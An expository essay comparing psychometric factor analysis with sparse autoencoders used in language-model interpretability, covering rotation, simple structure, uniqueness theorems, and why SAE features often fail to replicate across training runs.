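# Replicating interpretability features across training runs: lessons from factor analysis

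## Factor analysis and sparse autoencoders

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many observed variables, such as scores on mental tests, with a smaller number of unobserved variables called factors. Psychologists have used it since 1904, and much of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, developed around it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal activity of a larger network from a few active units out of thousands or millions. Researchers call these units features and use them to look for the concepts that a language model has learned.

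Factor analysis and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each produce a list of hidden variables, and the list may change, sometimes a lot, when the analysis is repeated. Researchers then have to decide which variables in the new list match those in the old one, and whether a variable that recurs corresponds to anything in the mind or network under study. Psychometricians have argued over both questions for about a century, while SAE researchers encountered them only in the 2020s.

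### The common factor model

*Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (Steiger, 1994) explains one motive for factor analysis with an example about house fires. If someone recorded every house fire in Canada for five years, the number of fire trucks sent would correlate strongly with the damage done. Big fires lead to both, so the correlation doesn't mean that fire trucks cause damage. Among fires of the same size, the correlation would disappear. A common factor is meant to account for correlations between test scores in the same way, but unlike the size of a fire, it has not been measured.

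The model is a single line:

y = Fx + e

Here y is the list of one person's scores on p tests, and x is that person's standing on m factors. F is a table of weights, called loadings, that each link one factor to one test. e is the part of each score that the factors leave unexplained. These leftovers must be uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so any correlation between two tests must come from the factors.

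In an example with invented numbers, four tests, in vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and picture puzzles, depend on one factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. All scores have mean zero and variance one. A child who is one unit above average on the factor should score about 0.8 in vocabulary; if she scores 1.1, the extra 0.3 is her e for that test. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so it is 0.56 for vocabulary and reading and 0.30 for arithmetic and puzzles.

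Four loadings have to account for six correlations, so a one-factor model can fail to fit. For instance, 0.56 × 0.30 has to equal the correlation of vocabulary with arithmetic (0.48) times that of reading with puzzles (0.35). Both products are 0.168. If the products from real scores differed by more than sampling error allows, one factor could not fully explain the correlations.

With several factors, the same reasoning gives Σ = FPF′ + U, where Σ is the table of covariances among the tests, P holds the correlations among the factors, F′ is F with its rows and columns swapped, and U contains the variance that belongs to each test alone. According to Steiger, the early factor analysts found it almost magical that they could test whether a few hidden variables might account for the scores without observing any of those variables. But with two or more factors, infinitely many versions of F reproduce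 the same correlations, and even choosing one version does not determine each person's x.

### The sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. Interpreting these numbers one at a time, neuron by neuron, works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

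Their suggested explanation is superposition. A network with more things to represent than neurons can represent each one as a different direction, meaning a combination of neurons. These directions overlap, but the network can tolerate this because few of the things occur at once. A direction that the network uses in this way is an underlying feature. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions, and whether its learned features match them is an open question for each SAE.

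In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest SAE has 33,554,432 features. For each token, such as "Bridge" in a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number per feature: it multiplies the token's activation by a learned set of weights, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. On an average token, fewer than 300 features are above zero. One feature in the largest SAE is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

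The second half, the decoder, adds the active features back together:

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, b is a constant, and dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction it writes. The decoder vectors together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts encoder and decoder jointly so as to make this quantity small, on average over tokens:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

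The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily activity counts against the SAE. (The decoder vectors here have length one. Without some such rule, training could lower the penalty for nothing, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match.)

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the dictionary has three vectors of length one, pointing east, north and north-east, and the activation lies one unit east and one unit north of the origin. We can reconstruct the activation exactly either from the east and north vectors, with a total activity of 2, or from the north-east vector alone, with a total activity of about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the single feature is used.

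This version is called a ReLU SAE, after the function that turns negative values into zeros. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. If the encoder computes 2.1, 0.4, 0.1 and −1.3 for four features, ReLU keeps the first three, and TopK with k = 2 keeps 2.1 and 0.4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) preferred TopK partly because the penalty pulls every active value toward zero. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic design, but ReLU and TopK matter most for what follows because they differ in how well their features reappear across training runs.

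### What each field hoped to find

Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared schoolchildren's ability to discriminate lights, weights and sounds with three gradings of their intelligence. According to Testa and Brandes's lecture slides, *On Charles Spearman's 1904 work* (2024), two of the gradings came from the eldest children, who ranked their schoolmates by common sense. All nine correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.38. Spearman took any correlation beyond chance to indicate "something common to both series", and from a wider set of such results he inferred a single general ability behind them all.

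He also expected the method to bring into psychology an exactness comparable only to that of quantitative chemical analysis. Its results would not depend on local conditions and any other worker could verify them, so he was promising replication from the start. At least in that passage, he left the psychological nature of the common element to "a later and very different task".

The corresponding hope for neural networks is about safety. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot support such a claim, because it only samples behaviour and the dangerous case may fall outside the sample. With a complete set of features, an auditor might be able to cover everything the model could do by checking each feature in turn. Finding a feature for deception would not be enough to show that the model lies.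 As Templeton and colleagues point out, knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, so the auditor would have to trace what the feature does. But with a complete list, the auditor would at least know where to look and that no feature was missing.

Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and others have disputed its premise. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) argues that a plan to enumerate all features and check each one depends on a strong hypothesis about how networks represent things, and that this strong hypothesis is probably false. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

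If a network has one correct decomposition and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same network should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, here the SAE's initial weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. If a second run finds features that the first one lacked, an auditor can infer little about the network from a feature's absence in the first run. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

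### Where the two methods part

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, notes that the common factor model can itself be viewed as a linear autoencoder. Most parts of the factor model correspond to parts of a sparse autoencoder.

| | Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | a person's scores on p tests (y) | the activation at one token (a) |
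| Hidden variables | the person's standing on the factors (x) | feature activations (fᵢ) |
| Weights | loadings (F) | decoder vectors (dᵢ) |
| Remainder | e, uncorrelated across tests by assumption | a − â, which training makes small |

Factor analysis fits only the correlations between variables, so two groups of people with identical correlation tables will yield identical factors, even if their individual scores differ. SAE training uses the individual activations, so it can exploit patterns that correlations don't capture, such as which directions are inactive on most tokens. A trained encoder also returns a definite value for every feature at every token, whereas the factor model has no such formula for the factor scores x.

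Factor analysis looks for fewer factors than tests, usually far fewer, and a good fit is evidence of real structure partly because the factors are so few. Explaining four tests with one ability, for example, is a bold hypothesis. SAEs usually have more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. Only a few of an SAE's features are active at a time, but even an SAE this sparse can fail to find structure. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a decoder vector for each, and would reveal no structure. Good reconstruction by an SAE is therefore weaker evidence of structure than a good fit by a factor model with few factors.

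SAEs are trained on many orders of magnitude more data than Spearman had. His first experiment used 24 children and his second used 36. With 24 children, correlations between two unrelated scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.21, a figure that Testa and Brandes checked by simulation, so any one of his correlations could have changed considerably in a new sample. Bricken and colleagues had 8 billion activations to train on, and Gao and colleagues had 40 billion tokens. Psychometricians developed many of their standards to cope with small samples, and when two studies disagreed, sample size was always a possible explanation. That explanation hardly applies to SAEs, since the two runs that Paulo and Belrose compared diverged even though they saw exactly the same data in the same order.

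SAE researchers can also test their features by intervening on them, which factor analysts could not do with their factors. Spearman compared general ability to electricity, which can be measured precisely even when its nature is unknown. Nobody can raise a child's general ability, hold everything else fixed, and see which test scores rise. Researchers routinely make this kind of change in a network. Templeton and colleagues changed the activations of individual features, including ones for deception and bias, and the model's output changed in ways that fitted their interpretations of those features. This evidence does not prove that the network itself computes with these features, and the same researchers concede that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

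### What can differ between two runs

"The features changed between runs" can mean several things, and researchers do not always distinguish them. In the narrowest case, only the seed changes, while the network, the text and the SAE's settings stay fixed. This case has almost no counterpart in psychometrics, because a factor analyst who runs the same estimation twice on the same correlations will ordinarily get the same loadings.

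Comparisons across seeds require checking what the seed controls and whether it varied. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses the seed to set both the SAE's initial weights and the sample of text for training and evaluation, so changing the seed changes both. Researchers can also hold the seed fixed without noticing. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. An earlier study had used SAEs from that collection to match features across neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, and its good results probably depended on the shared starting point.

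Changing the data means training the SAE on new text while keeping the network fixed. The nearest equivalent in factor analysis is giving the same tests to a new sample of people. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* raises the worry that some features describe the text more than the model, which comparing seeds on one dataset could not reveal.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, much as a factor analyst chooses whether to extract three factors or five. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the same layer. None of these is the definitive list of features, and a concept with a single feature in the small dictionary may have several in the large one. The choice between ReLU and TopK, and the value of k, are also decided by the researcher rather than determined by the network.

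Finally, the studied model itself can change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features reappear across seeds in a range of models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE variants. This still compares seeds within each model. Asking whether two models share a feature is more like asking whether a test measures the same ability in two countries. It is harder in one respect, because a vocabulary test is still a vocabulary test in another country, whereas neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, even if the networks differ only in their random starting weights. In the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, which used nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, SAEs carried over directly from one copy to another failed catastrophically.

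## Whether sparsity removes the freedom to rotate factors

Many loading tables F fit the same correlations, a problem psychometricians call rotational indeterminacy. Since the 1930s they have usually resolved it by preferring a table with many zeros. SAE researchers similarly prefer zeros when they train for sparsity. Under some conditions sparsity leaves only one solution, but when those conditions fail, two training runs can reach different ones.

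### How rotation leaves the correlations unchanged

Suppose the factors are uncorrelated, so that Σ = FPF′ + U shortens to Σ = FF′ + U. Take any orthogonal matrix T, which turns or reflects the axes without stretching anything, so that TT′ is the identity matrix. Replacing F with FT gives

(FT)(FT)′ = FTT′F′ = FF′

and the new loadings fit the correlations exactly as well as the old ones. The predicted test scores don't change either, provided that each person's factor scores turn along with the axes, from x to T′x. A larger sample is no help, because the two versions agree even on the correlations of the whole population.

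This invented example has two verbal and two spatial tests. The last two columns show the loadings after a 45-degree rotation.

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1, turned | Factor 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Puzzles | 0 | 0.6 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| Mazes | 0 | 0.6 | −0.42 | 0.42 |

Before the rotation, the correlation between vocabulary and reading is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After it, each factor contributes 0.32, so the correlation is still 0.64. Puzzles and mazes correlate at 0.36 both before and after. For vocabulary and puzzles, the rotated factors contribute −0.24 and +0.24, which add up to zero, the same correlation as before.

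A psychologist who saw the original loadings would probably report two unrelated abilities, one verbal and one spatial. The rotated loadings look more like a general ability that helps on all four tests, plus a tendency to do better on verbal tests than on spatial ones. The correlations fit both theories equally well.

(Four tests are too few for two factors in another way. Steiger points out that they never fix the unique variances in U, so the 0.64 could also come from loadings of 0.9 and 0.71. Adding tests will normally solve that problem, but it doesn't stop the axes from turning.)

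### Simple structure and varimax

Louis Leon Thurstone, the psychologist who extended factor analysis to several factors, proposed looking for the rotation with the most zero loadings, which he called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints his five rules for it from 1947. For example, every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and only a few tests should load on both factors in any pair. Thurstone also plotted the loadings on each pair of factors and looked for two streaks of points running out from the origin. If the points filled a circle evenly, he found no placement of the axes convincing unless an interpretation happened to seem right. Simple structure seemed so plausible to him that he was surprised when it met "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

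Thurstone turned the axes by hand and judged the plots by eye. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, which replaces that judgement with a formula. It chooses the rotation that maximises

V = Σ [mean of (loading⁴) − (mean of (loading²))²]

where the sum runs over the factors and each mean runs over the tests. The bracket is the variance of a factor's squared loadings, and it is large when some loadings are big and the others are close to zero. In the example, V is 0.135 for the original loadings and 0.010 for the turned ones. A turn of 45 degrees in fact gives the lowest value of any rotation here, so varimax would settle on the separate verbal and spatial abilities.

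But varimax returns an answer for any table of loadings, even one with no simple structure. Steiger puts "solved" in quotation marks when he describes Thurstone's remedy. He thinks that once computers made rotation easy, analysts overlooked the question of why many systems of variables should have simple structure. The theory that a general ability affects every test is coherent, and it predicts few zero loadings. If it were true, a method that looks for zeros could lead an analyst away from it.

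Zeros carry information when a researcher knows beforehand where they are. If three tests share one factor and no other, the correlations alone give the size of each loading. In the one-factor example from the previous section, vocabulary correlated at 0.56 with reading and 0.48 with arithmetic, and reading and arithmetic correlated at 0.42. The size of the vocabulary loading is therefore the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, which is 0.8. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to overlapping factors. Every factor needs at least three tests, and even then many patterns of zeros don't determine the loadings. In the slides *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, Sturma counts 562 patterns with at most seven tests and three factors that meet a preliminary condition, of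 which only 174 fix the loadings up to sign.

### When the shape of the data fixes the axes

The argument so far has used only correlations, but Rohe and Zeng argue that other information in the data can fix the axes. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian, or bell curve, looks the same after every rotation.

If two independent factors both follow a bell curve and we scale them to the same spread, a scatter plot of people's scores shows a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. If instead each factor is zero for most people, the points form a cross, with a crowd at the centre and two thin arms. Turning the cross by 45 degrees gives an X, which looks different from the original. The correlation is zero in both the cloud and the cross, so an analyst who kept only the correlations could not tell them apart.

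Varimax requires factors with a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a bell curve and is higher when rare, large values dominate. A factor that is 1 for one person in ten and 0 for everyone else has a kurtosis of about 8. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. If the factors are also independent, varimax recovers them in the limit of unlimited data, except for their order and sign.

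For example, they recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and kept eight components. Before rotation, the plots had streaks running at odd angles to the axes, and varimax lined them up with the axes. This partly answers Steiger. It lets an analyst check whether a particular dataset has enough simple structure to fix the axes, though it doesn't explain why nature should have such structure.

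This argument relies on zeros in the factor scores, whereas Thurstone's rules were about loadings. Zero scores are plausible for newspaper topics, since most articles have nothing to do with baseball, but less plausible for mental abilities, since few psychologists would say that most people have exactly zero verbal ability. SAE features are easily sparse enough. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the features that recurred in nearly every run were active on only 0.44% of tokens on average. However, training forces the learned features to be sparse, so their sparsity is not evidence that the underlying features are equally sparse.

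Independence is harder to assume, because a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and a feature for San Francisco will often be active in the same passage. Varimax also only rotates existing axes, so it can't return more factors than there are dimensions, and most SAEs have many more features than dimensions. Even in ordinary factor analysis, the number of factors tends to grow with the data. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, asks whether varimax still works in that case, or when the kurtosis falls toward 3, and leaves the exact conditions for later work.

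### A uniqueness theorem for sparse autoencoders

For dictionaries with more features than dimensions, Song and colleagues turn to a theorem that Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer published in 2015. In what follows, a code is the list of feature activations for one token, and a code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries differ from zero. Two dictionaries of the same size must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their vectors, if four conditions hold:

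- **Exact sparsity.** Each dictionary represents every activation with a k-sparse code.
- **No error.** Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly.
- **The spark condition.** Within each dictionary, two different k-sparse codes never produce the same activation.
- **Varied data.** The activations cover enough combinations of features, at enough different strengths.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, meaning the smallest set in which one vector is a linear combination of the others. The spark condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. If two different k-sparse codes produced the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries. The decoder vectors weighted by those entries would sum to zero, so they would be linearly dependent, which is impossible if the spark exceeds 2k.

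The dictionary of east, north and north-east vectors from the previous section has a spark of 3. With k = 1 the condition holds, since 3 is greater than 2, and a point to the north-east has only one code. With k = 2 the condition fails, since the spark would have to exceed 4, and the same point has two codes, one that uses north-east alone and one that adds east to north.

Under these conditions, sparsity singles out one set of directions, as Thurstone wanted zeros to do in factor analysis. A rotated dictionary could still reconstruct the activations, but many tokens would then need more than k features, whereas the original directions never need more than k.

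Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE toward meeting all of these conditions. The SAE keeps k values by design, and training reduces the reconstruction error. For the spark condition, they use a round trip that decodes any k-sparse code into an activation, encodes that activation, and must return the original code. If two codes produced the same activation, the encoder would have to return both for a single input, which no function can do. So an SAE that passes the round trip for every k-sparse code satisfies the spark condition, and establishing this doesn't require knowing the true features.

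Song and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, using 16 random directions in an 8-dimensional space as the true features. Each of the 50,000 activations was a sum of three of these features at random strengths. The TopK SAE had the correct number of features and the correct k = 3. They paired learned and true features one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarity across pairs, where 1 means perfect recovery. The TopK SAE scored 0.97, and a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63.

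The 0.97 is strong evidence that training can find the unique answer when one exists. The 0.63 may be very weak evidence, because an unrelated dictionary might have scored nearly as well. In eight dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions to a given vector typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers that only somewhat. The TopK result also depends on how well the SAE matches the data. When Song and colleagues gave the SAE too many or too few features, recovery or agreement between runs worsened.

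Other recovery theorems also have strict conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries (2026)* describes one by Cui and colleagues that assumes extreme sparsity and feature vectors with no positive overlap. Another, by Tang and colleagues, concerns an approximate training loss that is valid only when the features are sparse enough.

### The conditions in real sparse autoencoders

A TopK SAE nominally meets the sparsity condition, while a ReLU SAE may use 20 features on one token and 200 on the next. But a limit inside the SAE doesn't make the network's activations k-sparse. Nobody knows whether the network combines 64 underlying features at a given token, 30, or a number that depends on the sentence. In the artificial test, k was correct because the experimenters had generated the data.

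The reconstruction error is well above zero. In the main GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK SAEs with k = 64 explained 89.2% of the variance in the activations. Allowing more active features reduces the error but makes the spark condition harder to meet. When they raised k from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 86.2% to 90.2%, and the share of features that almost never reappeared in other runs more than doubled.

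Some error is tolerable in principle. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove an approximate version of uniqueness, in which the possible difference between two dictionaries shrinks to zero as the error does. Instead of the spark condition, they require the features used by any two tokens, taken together, to be close to perpendicular. Linear independence isn't enough when there is error, because two vectors half a degree apart are independent but almost interchangeable.

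Checking the spark condition directly on a large dictionary is infeasible because there are too many sets of 2k vectors. However, there are signs that learned dictionaries may violate it. Most SAEs allow only positive feature activations, while the theorem also allows negative values, and Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned dictionaries often contained a vector and its near opposite. A vector and its exact opposite are linearly dependent, so they would violate the condition even at k = 1.

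A poorly conditioned dictionary also does not determine the codes uniquely. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, a second encoder can be as accurate as the first while activating different features on some inputs. Two runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but activate different features on the same sentence. In Nelson and colleagues' runs on the small language model Pythia-160M, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active features overlapped by only 40%.

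As for varied data, the theorem guarantees uniqueness from a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² codes, where n is the number of features and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For the artificial test this is 940,800, but 50,000 activations were enough in practice, so that many codes are clearly not necessary. For the GPT-2 SAEs, with 16,384 features and k = 64, the number has more than 360 digits, but each SAE trained on only a billion tokens. The round-trip argument requires even more, because it assumes that every k-sparse code occurs in the training data. There are infinitely many such codes, including combinations that no text would produce. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption on finite data and suggest diverse training text as an approximation.

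Finally, the theorem covers dictionaries that already fit the data, not whether training will find them. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless artificial data from 4,096 random true features in 768 dimensions. A unique solution existed, but the design of ordinary TopK SAEs kept them from finding it, and they agreed poorly from run to run, with an average cosine of 0.61. Letting feature activations be negative, as they were in the data, raised this to 0.94. Adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty for poorly conditioned dictionaries raised it to 0.999.

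The same repairs didn't help on Pythia-160M. The version with the better encoder had the lowest error of those tested, but its runs agreed slightly less than those of the ordinary TopK SAE. If the theorem's other conditions had held, lower error should have made the dictionaries more similar. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training runs get stuck in different places. It is also possible that the activations have no unique sparse decomposition.

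### Where the freedom returns

Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case in which part of the dictionary violates the spark condition. They used 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions ("full-rank" features), while the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features at equal strength, and they trained several TopK SAEs on these data with different seeds.

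Every run recovered the 80 full-rank features almost perfectly. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, counting a feature as reappearing if another run has a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, while k = 8 requires a spark above 16. On average, 1.6 of the 20 features are active at once. When two are active, the SAE receives only their sum, a point in the plane that many other pairs of vectors could also produce. Within the plane, the analyst therefore faces something like the same ambiguity as with the two rotated factors.

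Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low match rate. At a threshold of 0.7, one vector matches about a quarter of the directions in a plane. If each run had learned 20 vectors spread around the plane, almost every one would have had a match in the next run. The low rate suggests that many of the learned vectors pointed partly out of the plane or that few of them described it.

The data still contained some information about the original 20 directions that the ordinary SAE had failed to extract. Gerasimov and colleagues picked out activations on which a single unstable feature was active, subtracted the well-recovered features, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's own vectors were. The method relied on knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model.

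To look for the same pattern in GPT-2, they trained 96 SAEs and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. The effective rank of the unstable features, an estimate of how many dimensions they occupy, was 59–65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as the other run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features by their decoder vectors worked almost as well on other runs.

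These results make it unlikely that unstable features are pure noise, since noise would have no preferred region. But 59% of 768 is about 450 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane, so the artificial model resembles GPT-2 only loosely. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can cause instability, and say they haven't proved that it produces every unstable feature in real models. Which features count as stable or unstable also depends on the two cut-offs, although the main trends held under reasonable changes to them.

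### Replicating a subspace without its features

A feature replicates when another run contains a single decoder vector that points in nearly the same direction. A subspace replicates when the vectors from one run, taken together, can rebuild those from the other, whether or not any two of them match. Gerasimov and colleagues measure this by projecting one run's vectors onto the subspace from another run and computing

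captured share = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

where the columns of X are the vectors from one run, P projects onto the subspace from the other, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. A share of 1 means that nothing lies outside the subspace.

In the example of the four mental tests, the captured share and the factor-by-factor comparison give very different results. The original and turned factors span exactly the same plane, so the captured share is 1. But the original verbal factor has a cosine of 0.8 with each turned factor, and the original spatial factor has an absolute cosine of 0.6 with each. With a threshold of 0.7, an analyst would conclude that the verbal factor had replicated twice and the spatial factor had disappeared, even though neither analysis found anything that the other had missed.

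A replicated subspace shows where in the activations to look again, but a label such as "deception" belongs to a single direction, and the next run may divide the same subspace into different directions. Large subspaces also replicate easily. A random subspace of 450 dimensions out of 768 captures on average 59% of any set of vectors, and the full space captures everything. A captured share therefore means little without the dimension of the subspace and the share that a random subspace of that size would capture.

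## Factor scores that the data do not determine

Settling on one table of loadings does not make the factor itself unique, as Steiger points out. This is true whether there is only one factor, and so no axes to rotate, or the analyst has chosen the axes with a rule such as varimax. Many different variables, each with its own set of scores for the people tested, relate to the tests exactly as the loadings specify. Psychometricians call this factor indeterminacy.

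### An estimate plus an arbitrary part

The earlier example had tests of vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and puzzles, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on one factor. The best estimate of a child's standing on that factor is a weighted sum of her four scores:

x̂ = 0.48 × vocabulary + 0.30 × reading + 0.20 × arithmetic + 0.14 × puzzles

In general, x̂ = F′Σ⁻¹y when the factors are uncorrelated, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of correlations. No other weighted sum of the tests correlates more strongly with the factor. But x̂ cannot be the factor, because the factor has a variance of 1 in the model and x̂ has a variance of 0.78. Rescaling x̂ to a variance of 1 wouldn't help, because Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, proves that no weighted sum of the tests can be the factor. The model has five uncorrelated variables, the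 factor and the four leftovers in e, and four tests span only four dimensions.

So every variable that fits as the factor contains something from outside the tests:

x = x̂ + u

Here u must be uncorrelated with all four tests and have a variance of 0.22, which brings the total to 1. The model asks nothing else of it. If children's height happened to be uncorrelated with the tests, we could rescale each child's height to a variance of 0.22 and use that as u. The new x would still correlate at 0.8 with vocabulary and 0.7 with reading, because height adds nothing to either correlation. The leftovers of those two tests would have a covariance of

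0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0

as the model demands, and the same sum works for every other pair. An "ability" made partly of height therefore passes every requirement. So does a version that subtracts height instead of adding it. The first correlates with height at 0.46 and the second at −0.46. If a child's x̂ is 0.5 and her height contributes 0.6, she is well above average on one version (1.1) and slightly below average on the other (−0.1).

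A psychologist would reject height, but only because of outside knowledge, since nothing in the test scores rules it out. More plausible candidates remain. Johnson compares a u that follows a bell curve with one that is strongly skewed. Both reproduce the test scores perfectly, but only the skewed one suggests that a small group of people have an exceptional amount of the ability.

This problem is separate from both sampling error and rotation, which changes the loadings and needs at least two factors. The 0.22 describes the whole population, so testing more children would make the estimated loadings more precise but would not reduce the 0.22. Only adding tests or using better ones can reduce it.

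### How different two versions can be

In 1955 the psychometrician Louis Guttman gave a measure of how far apart two versions of a factor can lie. Let R² be the share of the factor's variance that the tests can predict, which is also the variance of x̂. Take two versions, x = x̂ + u and x* = x̂ + u*. Both have a variance of 1, so their correlation equals their covariance. Since x̂ is uncorrelated with u and u*, that covariance is R² plus the covariance of u with u*. Each of these has a variance of 1 − R², so their covariance can't fall below −(1 − R²), the value it takes when u* = −u. Therefore

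lowest correlation = R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1

With a single factor, R² = S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the tests and λ is each test's loading. A test with a loading of 0.5 adds 0.25/0.75, or one third, to S, so n such tests give R² = n/(n + 3).

| Tests with loadings of 0.5 | R² | Correlation of x̂ with any version | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
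| 5 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 57 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

With three tests, two uncorrelated variables can both serve as the factor. Below R² = 0.5, the two can be negatively correlated. Johnson warns that many correlations in research on intelligence lie between 0.3 and 0.6, and that if R falls in that range, the lowest possible correlation between the two variables is between −0.82 and −0.28. This is too pessimistic for a whole battery of tests, because R combines the tests and already reaches 0.71 with three modest ones. But using five tests is common, and the minimum correlation is then 0.25, which is still low.

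Simple structure can make factor scores less determinate, because the more zero loadings a factor has, the fewer tests there are to determine its scores. Peeters therefore recommends estimating first and rotating toward simple structure afterwards, rather than forcing loadings to zero during estimation.

### Wilson against Spearman, and the revivals

The mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson discovered the problem shortly after Spearman published *The Abilities of Man* in 1927. He tried to explain it to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him. In a 1928 review of the book in *Science*, Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as g, Spearman's name for general ability. Spearman defended the uniqueness of g in papers published in 1929, 1933 and 1934. Meanwhile, the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio split g into a determinate and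 an indeterminate part, and showed that the indeterminate part vanishes as the number of tests approaches infinity.

According to Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels*, psychologists then lost or forgot the early debate while they were developing and popularising factor analysis with several factors. Textbooks were little help, and Steiger complains in his 1994 paper that writers committed to the factor model usually omit at least one of its indeterminacies or describe it in misleading clichés.

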